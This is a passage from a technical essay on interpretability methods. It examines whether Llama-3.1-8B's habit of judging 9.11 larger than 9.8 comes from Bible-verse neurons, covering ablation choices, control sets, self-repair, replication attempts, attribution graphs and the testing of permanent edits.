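*x*′ = *x* − Σ(*a* − *b*)*v*

where *v* is a neuron's list of output weights and the sum runs over the group. Zero ablation sets *b* to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over some collection of text, and resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

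Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it may be unusual for a neuron that is nearly always active, and later layers may work poorly on inputs they rarely receive. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) distinguishes two ways ablation harms a model. It removes information the neuron was supplying, and it adds noise by moving the model's internal state away from its normal range. An investigator can learn what the neuron does only from the harm caused by the missing information.

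The researchers replaced half of the units inside the attention layers of Mistral 7B, a model of similar size to Llama-3.1-8B. The share of next tokens that Mistral predicted correctly fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, to 50% with averages and to 51% with each unit's most common value. With values taken from random inputs, it fell to between 18% and 27%, depending on the kind of input. Resampling, in this crude form, added a lot of noise, while the difference between zeros and averages was small. The researchers avoided MLP neurons because their activation function makes them harder to analyse. They also replaced a much larger share of units than Transluce, which changed about one neuron in a thousand. The noise from zeroing a few hundred Llama neurons may well be slight, but repeating the test with averages is an easy way to check.

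The result of mean ablation depends on which texts supply the average. A neuron that fires at 2.0 on every decimal comparison and at 0.1 on ordinary text could be one of the causes of the error. Replacing its activation with its average over decimal comparisons would leave it at 2.0 and change nothing, because that average removes only the differences between comparisons. Replacing it with the average over ordinary text would nearly switch the neuron off. This also removes what the comparisons have in common, so the ordinary-text average is the one to use if the model treats all short decimals as verse numbers.

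The investigator also has to choose which tokens to intervene on. Intervening on every token of the prompt and the reply is easy, but it can affect how the model phrases its answer as well as how it compares the numbers. A narrower intervention is more informative. If the suspect neurons fire on the "11" of "9.11", the investigator can change them only on that token. If the error disappears, the neurons' response to that number must have contributed to it. If the error disappears only when the change extends to the reply, the neurons may be acting where the model writes its answer.

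The sign of the activation also matters. A neuron whose positive values are labelled "Bible verses" might have an activation of −3 on the decimal question. Zeroing it would remove something the label doesn't describe and move the activation toward the positive, biblical side. To change the neuron only on tokens where its sign matches its label, the investigator can replace *a* with the smaller of *a* and 0 if the label describes positive values, or with the larger of the two if it describes negative ones.

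### Control sets

Random neurons are a useful but weak control, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given question and zeroing them changes almost nothing. If the Bible neurons have an average activation of 0.5 on the decimal questions and the random ones 0.05, with output weights of similar size, switching off the Bible neurons changes the residual stream much more. The size of that change alone could explain why switching them off has a greater effect on the model's answers.

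A matched control set removes this difference. For each suspect neuron, the investigator picks another from the same layer with about the same activation on the same tokens. A further check is to compare the length of the vector Σ(*a* − *b*)*v* for the two sets, since neurons whose outputs point the same way add up to a bigger change than neurons whose outputs partly cancel. Different control sets rule out different explanations:

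| Control set of equal size | What a similar gain from it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layers | Almost any small disturbance in those layers improves the answers |
| Neurons that are equally active on the questions | Disturbing active neurons improves the answers, whatever their labels |
| The neurons nearest to an unrelated query, such as "cooking" | Removing any group with a common theme improves the answers |

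Transluce's random sets make the first explanation unlikely, though those sets may have come from different layers than the Bible neurons. Transluce reports nothing about the other two. An unrelated theme is a fair comparison only if its neurons are also active on questions about decimals. Cooking neurons may be inactive on these questions, while neurons for general themes such as punctuation or question words are more likely to be active.

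One control set is not enough to show how much the results vary. With *m* control sets, of which *k* do at least as well as the suspect set, the investigator can estimate how often a control set would match it:

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If none of the matched sets reaches 76%, *p* is 0.01 with 99 sets but 0.20 with four, even if all four score close to 55%. The sets are quick to generate and each needs only one run through the questions, so there is little reason to use only a few.

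It also helps to count replies that give neither number. Badly disrupted models sometimes produce nonsense, and a test that scores only the replies it can parse may hide this. To avoid this problem, Sandoval (2025) recorded incoherent replies separately from wrong ones in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*.

### Held-out questions

An investigator makes many choices, including which concept to target, how many neurons to change and what value to set them to. Each choice can overfit the questions used to make it. The usual safeguard is to make all the choices using one set of questions, then test the resulting intervention once on a different set.

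All four wordings of a question such as "9.8 or 9.11" have to go into the same group, either development or test. If they are split between the groups, the test mostly repeats what the investigator has already seen. A stricter option is to split by the whole-number part. The investigator could develop the intervention on numbers from 1 to 9 and test it on numbers from 20 to 29, which are too high for months and match chapters in fewer books of the Bible. A weaker effect on these higher numbers would be informative, because a model that reads decimals as dates has less reason to do so with 24.11.

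New wordings are worth holding back as well. "Which is larger?" doesn't specify that the numbers are decimals. *Which one is larger?* (2025), a personal log of tests on chat models, records a plan to add "as decimals" to the question after GPT-5 pointed out a flaw in its wording. The log's tests had already switched from 9.9 and 9.11 to 3.9 and 3.11, in case the famous pair was in the models' training data. The log is weak evidence about any particular model, but both precautions are sound. A model may have memorised the answer to the published question and still make the same mistake with other numbers.

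### Why a null result does not clear a neuron

Transluce's climbing lead failed, but climbing neurons may still play a part in the error. A model can compensate for the loss of one of its parts, which researchers call self-repair. Llama did this when Shilov and colleagues removed just one of the six vowel neurons.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the phenomenon by separating two quantities. The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside what later layers do with that output. The total effect is how far the logit moves when the component is ablated. If nothing compensated and no later layer used the output, ablation would lower the logit by exactly the direct effect. They therefore defined

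self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Someone who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using text like the models' training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, leaving a small effect, and it was erratic. The model might compensate fully for a missing head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes it overcompensated and did better without the head. An average over many prompts can hide this variation.

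Part of the compensation comes from a step that researchers often ignore. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a component tends to shrink the stream, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. The resulting change in the logit is

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect effect

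If the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit drops by only 0.21, even though no other component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the stream on all the tokens where the head mattered most. Llama's version of this rescaling step works the same way.

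Measuring the difference between the logits of "11" and "8" largely avoids this part of the problem. The final rescaling multiplies both logits by the same factor, so a difference of 1.0 becomes 1.02 and the preferred token stays the same. Other forms of self-repair can still affect the difference. Some MLP neurons partly erase what earlier components have written. When an earlier component is switched off, they have less to erase, which restores some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that only a few neurons do most of this erasing on a given prompt, but the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

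They studied attention heads, and a single MLP neuron might behave differently, but a lack of effect is still weak evidence that a neuron doesn't matter. The investigator can zero related neurons together and record logits as well as answers. A null result is more convincing if the same procedure detects an effect that other researchers have already established in the model, such as the one from the six vowel neurons. Even then, the model may normally use the zeroed neurons and still be able to do the task without them.

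Self-repair affects positive results less. If the model had compensated for some of the missing Bible neurons, their normal contribution would be larger than 21 points. But self-repair makes percentages of "the effect explained" unreliable, because the neurons' separate contributions may not add up to the effect of removing them together.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Bible-verse test. Sandoval came closest, studying the same error in the same model using Monitor's published code. The paper reports that the error depends on how the prompt is formatted. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs when the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", and in 95% of runs in the official chat format. It was right every time when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

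If that holds, it is an important qualification to any explanation of the error based on neuron labels. The two numbers are the same in all three formats, so neurons that respond to "9.11" as a verse or a date should have something to respond to in each. Sandoval used Monitor to compare activations on the "9.11" tokens and found little change between the chat format, which failed, and the one that worked. The most active neuron listed had an activation of 1.80 in the failing format and 1.68 in the working one. The listed neurons are not Transluce's Bible set, but a rerun should include this comparison. If the Bible neurons fired equally in both formats, they could still contribute to the error, but something else would have to explain why the format matters.

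Sandoval then tried to fix the error by changing eight neurons in layers 7 to 15. He chose them because they were more active at the end of the failing prompt than at the end of the working one. In one experiment, he set them to fixed values between 0 and −5 and repeated the procedure with eight random neurons from the same layers. In another, he shifted their activations towards the values they had when the model answered correctly, but this never fixed the error. He took the failure as strong evidence that the neurons behind the error are also needed for correct comparisons.

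A simpler explanation is that the neurons hardly differed between the two cases. Most of the recorded differences were about 0.06, so even a tenfold shift would have moved a neuron by only 0.6. Self-repair could also have hidden a small effect. Results from eight neurons selected by activation are weak evidence about 500 neurons selected by label. Sandoval did fix the failure completely with a different kind of intervention, copying attention outputs at layer 10 from the working format into the failing one.

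The paper also has inconsistencies that call for caution. Its appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, but according to the main text, this prompt always fails. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely token, so repeated runs of one prompt should give the same answer. A thousand runs would then provide little more evidence than one, and it is unclear how they could produce a 95% error rate. In a comparison with other models, he reports ten runs per model but error rates such as 85% and 5%, which ten runs cannot produce.

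The tests on other number pairs are more useful, if they are accurate. In the question-and-answer format, the model failed on 9.8 against 9.11 and on 10.9 against 10.11, but it was right about 8.7 against 8.12. These mixed results would fit Transluce's baseline of 55%, but they would also fit an account in which particular numbers, such as 9.11, have associations that others lack. Even the layer 10 repair, which worked perfectly on 9.8 against 9.11, failed on the similar pair 10.9 against 10.11.

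A user's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar fix for a different error. When asked how many *r*s are in "berry", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This suggests that the method can fix errors other than the decimal comparison. But this is a single question with no control set, and people whose attempts fail are less likely to write about them.

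### Whether current models still make the error

The leading models have largely stopped making this kind of mistake. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on finding the smallest or largest number in a list, sorting numbers and placing a number in the right interval. Almost all had perfect accuracy on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and the researchers call these tasks "effectively solved". They told the models not to use calculators but could not check what the commercial ones did internally, so they treat the scores as an upper bound.

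*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still describes the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 as a frequent error in state-of-the-art models. Its own tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 don't include a separate result for that pair. They do show that Claude can compare much longer decimals than the other two before its accuracy drops below 90%. Very long decimals may therefore still cause errors, but these results are poor evidence that the leading models fail on short ones.

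Smaller open models are less reliable. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares 9.11 with 9.8 step by step. It correctly notes that the whole-number parts are equal, then reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. These written steps treat the decimal parts as whole numbers, though they may not match the model's internal computation.

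Language models make related errors when numbers are written in unfamiliar notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked several small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, but a simple classifier could identify the larger number from their internal activations more than 90% of the time. The activations therefore often contained the information needed for the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. An intervention like Transluce's might raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new about numbers, at least in models of this size. Their weights are public, so an investigator can run the missing controls on them, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and questions such as whether 9.1 or 9.85 is larger.

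## Why a repaired answer does not settle the cause

Switching off 500 neurons with Bible-related labels corrected nearly half of Llama's errors on Transluce's decimal questions. Those neurons probably contribute to the error, but the result doesn't show that Llama was treating the numbers as Bible verses. Other explanations could also account for the improvement. Sandoval repaired the error in the same model by changing attention at layer 10, without switching off the Bible neurons.

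### Three explanations for the same gain

The simplest explanation is that the labels are correct and Llama partly treats 9.11 and 9.8 as chapter and verse. Verse 11 comes after verse 8, so the Bible neurons push Llama towards answering that 9.11 is larger. If so, the error should depend on whether the numbers could be verses. No book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters, so 212.11 and 212.8 can't be verses. If Llama errs as often on that pair as on 12.11 and 12.8, and switching off the neurons helps as much, that would be evidence against the verse explanation. The error should also become more common when a sentence about the Psalms comes before the question, but not when a sentence about cooking does.

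Another possibility is that too many concepts are active at once, whichever concepts they are. The number 9.11 activates neurons for scripture, terrorism and other subjects, and each adds a vector to the residual stream that the comparison also uses. Switching off any large group of these neurons might therefore help. If this explanation is right, switching off an equally active group with an unrelated theme should work as well as switching off the Bible group, and the sentence about cooking should do as much harm as the one about the Psalms. Accuracy should also rise on questions where the longer number is larger. Transluce's results give this idea little support, since suppressing climbing neurons failed and removing three concepts together helped barely more than removing one. But the climbing neurons may already have been almost inactive on these questions.

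The neurons could also be polysemantic. A neuron that fires strongly on "John 3:16" might fire weakly on any number after a punctuation mark, and this weak firing might help Llama treat the digits after the mark as a whole number. That treatment is right for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8, so switching the neurons off should make Llama worse at saying which version is newer. If the verse explanation is correct, switching them off should harm answers about verse order but not about software.

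Some neurons in this model serve several subjects at once. Shilov and colleagues draw on work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition both in plain sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. An explainer shown only the calendar texts might label such a neuron "months".

Ni attributes this kind of error to tokenisation and says the model compares only the last tokens of the two numbers, such as "11" and "8". But token IDs are arbitrary, so the model must have learned to represent "11" and "8" as quantities before it can put them in the wrong order. Ni's account therefore gives one possible mechanism for the whole-number habit, and it is compatible with the polysemantic explanation. If Ni is right, models that split numbers into single digits should make fewer errors. Mistral 7B does this, and Sandoval reports a much lower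 error rate for it than for Llama. But that result comes from the same comparison whose percentages ten runs cannot produce.

### How models represent numbers

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* describes a representation that could make the whole-number habit more likely. Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number from the activations of Llama 3 8B. Each probe places the ten digits at equal steps around a circle, with digit *t* at 36*t* degrees. From about the third layer on, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of numbers held out from training. Reading the number as one quantity, on a single circle with 2,000 positions, worked less than 1% of the time.

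If the model uses these digits, moving a digit's representation to the opposite side of its circle should add five to that digit in the model's answer, ignoring any carry. For example, flipping the middle digit of 375 should make the model complete "375 + 0 =" with 325. In tests, Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Swapping in a random number would have been exactly right about 0.1% of the time. The model therefore makes some use of the digits, though it may also hold the number in other forms.

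Comparing digit by digit gives the right answer only if the model lines up the places correctly. In the whole numbers 8 and 11, the 8 is in the units place and the first 1 is in the tens place, so 11 is larger. In .8 and .11, the 8 and the first 1 are both in the tenths place, so .8 is larger. Llama has a single token for every whole number up to 999, and it may represent "11" after a decimal point much as it does elsewhere. That would produce the error without any biblical content. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, so this explanation is still a conjecture, although Sandoval cites their finding as the reason for the decimal error.

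A model's activations may also contain the right comparison when its answer is wrong, as Yuchi and colleagues found for pairs with one number in scientific notation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% of the questions correctly, while a classifier that read its activations got 95% right. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, apparently copying the example in the prompt. If something similar happens with decimals, switching off neurons might only weaken a bad habit in how the model picks its answer.

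One reason for caution is that a classifier can find information in the activations that the model never uses, as the researchers acknowledge. Another is their footnote reporting that the models were 100% accurate when both numbers had the same notation, as 9.8 and 9.11 do. Yet their prompt used "Q:" and "A:", the layout in which Sandoval's model always failed. The worked example in their prompt or their choice of numbers could explain why their results differ from Sandoval's.

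### What Sandoval's repair shows

Sandoval's best evidence is that the layer-10 swap worked in both directions. Copying attention outputs from the working format, which ends in "Answer:", into the failing one corrected its answer, and copying them the other way made the working format fail. The same swap at layer 9 or 11 had no such effect, and copying a whole layer's output made the model produce gibberish. If the report is accurate, attention at layer 10 carries something that determines the answer to this question.

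The paper claims that the repair generalises, with success on 80% of the number pairs tested. Its own table does not support that:

| Pair | Format ending in "Answer:" | Format with "Q:" and "A:" | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
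| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |

Only two pairs showed the error, and the repair worked on one of them. The 80% seems to include the three pairs that Llama already got right. One success in two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the success rate. Sandoval's interval of 99.7% to 100% comes from counting 1,000 repeats of one prompt at temperature 0 as independent trials.

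The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 isn't a fair test either. Llama's answer in the supposedly working format was unclear, so there was no correct run to copy from. That leaves only one pair on which anyone has properly tested the repair. Llama stores "10" as one token, just like "9", contrary to Sandoval's suspicion that two-digit numbers are tokenised differently.

Llama got three of the five pairs right, which suggests that it does not always treat the digits after the point as a whole number. If it did, it would have failed on those three too, since 12 is greater than 7, 85 is greater than 9 and 25 is greater than 4. Both failures involve ".11", but two cases are too few to support a conclusion. All five pairs also have the same flaw as Transluce's questions, because the shorter number is always the larger.

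Several details make it hard to know what the swap carried over. The "Q:" at the start of the failing prompt shifts every later word, and the paper describes copying position by position from the beginning. The output computed at one word would then be copied to a different word, so the swap is unlikely to have transferred a clean reading of each number. The paper also converts each layer's residual stream directly into token probabilities to find where the two formats diverge. At layer 25, the token "9" had a probability of about 22% in the working format and 0.3% in the failing one, where "both" was the most likely token. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9", so the higher probability shows only that the model was about to begin its reply with a number.

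Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, the units that each gather information from earlier tokens. Sandoval's most surprising claim is that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, that seven never are, and that odd-numbered heads never help. Elsewhere he writes that the repair needs all 32 heads, and in a figure caption that each even-numbered head is enough by itself. The reported running time is also implausible. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each would take about 6.6 million runs. He reports a total of four to five hours on one GPU handling one prompt at a time, which implies at least 360 runs a second, far faster than such a setup can run a model of this size. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the claims about heads shouldn't be part of any explanation.

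The paper also labels SAE features at layer 10, for example "magnitude comparator" and "length confusion". Sandoval inferred these labels from activation patterns and acknowledges not testing the features causally. The features come from Llama Scope, whose SAEs were trained on the base model, but he was studying the chat version.

### How repairs at different places can all succeed

Suppose that the Bible neurons add 0.6 to the difference between the logits of "11" and "8", that a signal triggered by the prompt's format adds 0.7, and that a correct comparison of the decimals subtracts 0.9. The total is 0.4, so Llama answers 9.11. Removing the Bible neurons brings the total to −0.2, and removing the format signal brings it to −0.3, so either repair produces the right answer. Strengthening the correct comparison from 0.9 to 1.4 also works, although nothing was wrong with that comparison. Removing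 the Bible neurons subtracts 150% of the original 0.4, and removing the format signal subtracts 175%, so these percentages can't be shares of the cause.

A repair can also work at any of several points on a single path. If the format changes attention, attention changes neurons in later layers, and those neurons change the answer, blocking any one of these steps can repair the answer. An intervention near the output may have even less to do with the cause. For example, raising the logit of "8" would fix every question where "8" is right without showing why the model had preferred "11".

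Transluce and Sandoval in effect also explained different things. Sandoval compared two formats with the same numbers, so his repair is evidence about why Llama fails in one format and succeeds in the other. Transluce switched neurons off within one set of questions, so its result is evidence about what makes the wrong answer likely in that setting. The numbers could trigger a whole-number reading that affects the answer only in certain formats. Both repairs would then work, but neither would have found the whole cause.

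### Labels for what a neuron promotes

Transluce's labels don't show whether a Bible neuron makes "11" more or less likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways of labelling a neuron by its effect on the output. One of them, VocabProj, uses the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into logits:

*w* = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

Here *v* is the neuron's list of output weights, *W* is the matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The result *w* has one entry per token, high for tokens the neuron promotes and low for tokens it suppresses. GPT-4o-mini writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, TokenChange, holds the neuron at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, then gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed the most. VocabProj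 follows only the direct path from the neuron to the output, whereas TokenChange also captures effects through later layers.

A label based on the words a feature promotes can show something that the activating texts don't. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 SAE features in a Gemma model. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label complemented or broadened the other. The researchers chose only features whose labels had passed tests of both kinds, so agreement may be lower among features in general.

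To test whether a label described a feature's effect on output, the researchers steered the model with that feature and with two random ones, then asked GPT-4o-mini which of the three sets of generated text matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Output-based labels usually did better on this test but worse at predicting which texts activate the feature. For units in MLP layers, even the best labels reached only about 45% to 50%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

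An investigator of the decimal error can skip the label and look up the entries of *w* for "11" and "8". If a Bible neuron has a positive activation and its entry for "11" is higher, it pushes directly towards the wrong answer. This check is least reliable for neurons in early layers, which act mostly through later ones. For those, the investigator can run TokenChange on the failing questions instead of random passages. A neuron that makes the model treat digits as a whole number may promote no particular word, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods work poorly for functions that are hard to express in words.

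### Attribution graphs

Measuring a single neuron's effect on the answer does not show the steps between the question and the answer. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps. Its nodes are the input tokens, the neurons or features that mattered, and the candidate output tokens. Each link estimates how much one node contributed to another. Grouping and naming the nodes of one graph by hand can take a researcher an hour or two.

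Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first select neurons with RelP, tracing back from the five likeliest next tokens. For each neuron they then calculate how much of its activation came from each earlier token and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Two neurons belong together only if they are alike in both respects:

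similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

Here *a* is the similarity of their inputs and *c* the similarity of their outputs. Negative values count as zero. If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that both respond to "9.11" but push the answer in opposite directions therefore end up in different groups. A language model writes several labels for each group, and a simulator picks the best one, much as in Transluce's database.

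The researchers also found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A label written from the words around a highlighted token can therefore miss an earlier word that mattered.

The first test of the system used a question that researchers already understood well, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Llama answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that promotes the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas". Switching off most other groups individually had little effect.

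The more practical test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. The system sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers changed one group at a time and collected 50 replies for each change. With no change, 28% of replies gave harmful advice.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies, group switched off | Harmful replies, activations doubled |
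|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" made harmful advice much more common, as the label suggests. Removing the group triggered by the word "ridiculous" had an equally strong opposite effect, though few people would have searched for that group. Two other groups had the opposite effect to what their labels suggest. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. With 50 replies per condition, each percentage has a standard error of up to about seven points, which is too small to explain either reversal. Even labels based on traced effects therefore need to be tested by intervention.

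A good score from the simulator doesn't remove that need. On eight groups of neurons that people had already picked out for the Dallas question, the automated labels for what the neurons promote scored 0.81 on average, against 0.65 for an expert's. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had 20 attempts at each label, and Arora and colleagues also used it to score the labels, so the scoring may have favoured the model's own wording.

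Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

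This method would be a poor choice for the decimal error. It groups features by their descriptions, without using their layers, their token positions or the links between them. Neurons labelled "Bible" would form a Bible group even if they were all used to compare numbers. Patel and colleagues told the model to avoid groups based on uninformative patterns such as punctuation, which might remove a group that responds to digits after a full stop. When they tried the method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure found in earlier research. They tested it only on Gemma 2 2B and present it as a source of hypotheses.

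### Neurons grouped by their effect before anyone labels them

Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without using labels. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution for the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering program to find tightly linked groups of up to 128 neurons.

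A group of neurons had to pass three tests on new prompts. First, removing the group had to change the model's predictions substantially. Second, removing all the MLP neurons in the same layers, except a few that are active almost everywhere, also had to change the predictions substantially. Third, removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the group and those few had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. In the decimal case, Transluce showed that removing the Bible neurons changes answers, but nobody has tried the third test, which would mean keeping them and removing the other neurons in their layers to see whether the error persists.

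Some of the groups do arithmetic. One has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. After a text reporting 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicted "three" as the next word. With the group removed, it predicted "four". Another group, of 42 neurons, handles multiplication, and removing it led the model to complete 17 × ? = 799 with 43 instead of 47. Groups like these could plausibly help compare numbers, and a search for "Bible" would be unlikely to find them.

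In the group that favours vowel-initial words after "an", one neuron in layer 14 reproduces most of the effect on its own, but the others can compensate if it is removed. Not every group has such backups. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the groups after they had been identified, so an inaccurate label can't affect which neurons are in a group. It based each label on up to 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests, along with the model's predictions before and after the group was removed. Common phrases such as "make up" account for 42% of the labelled groups, and retrieval and computation for less than 4%. The procedure is also limited for the decimal case because the researchers studied the base model, and they measured and changed neurons only at the last token of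 a prompt. It would miss neurons that act on the "11" in the middle of a question.

### Experiments that would decide the decimal case

All the experiments below need decimal pairs in which the longer number is sometimes larger, and a score based on the difference between the logits of the two competing tokens.

An investigator could split the 500 Bible neurons by what they respond to at the activation levels they reach on decimal questions. Some may respond to verses but not to times, prices or software versions, while others may respond to digits after any punctuation mark. Switching off each group separately, with equally active control sets for comparison, would test the verse explanation against the polysemantic one. If switching off the verse-specific neurons produces the gain, the labels were right. If switching off the rest produces it, Llama has a general tendency to treat digits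 after punctuation as whole numbers, which Transluce's explainer described by its most striking examples. Similar gains from both groups and from the controls would favour the crowding explanation. Repeating the ablation on questions about software versions, where the whole-number reading is correct, would show whether the model needs the same neurons there.

The suspect neurons should also be able to cause the error. Llama reportedly gets the wrong answer when comparing 9.8 and 9.11 but the right one when comparing 8.7 and 8.12 in the same format. The investigator can copy the suspect neurons' activations on each number from the failing question to the matching positions in the successful one. If Llama then answers that 8.12 is larger, and copying the activations of equally active control neurons doesn't have this effect, something in the suspect neurons' activations produces the error.

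To test whether this repair and Sandoval's interrupt the same path, the investigator can switch off the Bible neurons in layers 0 to 9 while holding the output of layer 10's attention at its values from the failing run. Suppose that switching them off normally lowers the logit difference from 0.8 to 0.3. If the difference stays at 0.8 when attention is held fixed, the neurons act through layer 10's attention, and the two repairs interrupt the same path. If it still falls to 0.3, the neurons act by a separate route. Bible neurons in later layers can't influence layer 10's attention, so they need a separate test. The investigator also needs to repeat Sandoval's swap with the words aligned, on many pairs that fail in one format and succeed in the other.

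A classifier like the one Yuchi and colleagues used could show whether the fault affects the comparison or comes after it. The investigator trains it on decimal questions that Llama answers correctly, including some where the longer number is larger, and applies it to the questions Llama gets wrong. If the classifier picks 9.8 while Llama answers 9.11, the activations contain the correct comparison, and the fault may lie in how the model turns it into an answer. If the classifier picks 9.11 but changes to 9.8 when the Bible neurons are turned off, those neurons affect the comparison.

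## From a finding to a repair: side effects and alternatives

Suppose further experiments confirm that the Bible neurons contribute to the decimal error, and a developer wants to turn them off permanently. Transluce needed them off only while Llama answered questions about decimals, but a repaired model would have to answer every other question without them too.

Making the change permanent is relatively easy. Replacing a neuron's output weights *v* with zeros has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every token, and the edited model needs no extra code and runs at its usual speed. For mean ablation, the developer also adds the fixed vector Σ*bv* to the layer's output. Interventions limited to certain tokens or to one polarity need code that runs alongside the model. Removing an SAE feature does too, because measuring how strongly the feature is active on each token requires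 running the SAE.

### What to measure before leaving neurons off

A developer needs four kinds of test before relying on such an edit.

| What to test | Example for the Bible neurons | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The target task, with new questions | Unseen decimals, with the longer number sometimes larger | The repair fits only the questions used to find it |
| Related tasks | Whole numbers, dates and software versions | Correct comparisons rely on the same neurons |
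| General ability | A broad benchmark and ordinary chat requests | The neurons do work that their labels leave out |
| Tasks that need the concept | Which comes first, Psalm 9:8 or Psalm 9:11? | The repair has removed knowledge along with the error |

Transluce reported results only for the target task, with no figures for other comparisons, general ability or questions about the Bible, so its results don't show whether the edited model was better overall. The random control sets don't show this either, because Transluce tested them only on decimals.

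Side effects are harder to measure than the repair itself, because they are usually smaller. The original and edited models answer the same questions, so the useful quantities are *b*, the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and *c*, the share that go from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by *c* − *b*, and the standard error of that change on *n* questions is

SE = √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*]

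If a repair makes 3% of answers worse and 2% better, accuracy falls by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions the standard error is 0.7 points, so the test can't distinguish this loss from no loss. With 10,000 questions it is 0.22 points, which is small enough to detect the loss. Finding "no significant drop" on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the repair did no harm. It is better to decide beforehand how large a drop would be acceptable and then use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

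A general benchmark can also miss severe damage to a narrow subject, so the removed concept needs its own set of questions. If one question in 200 concerns the Bible, and accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 40%, the overall score drops by only 0.2 points.

### Damage to other tasks

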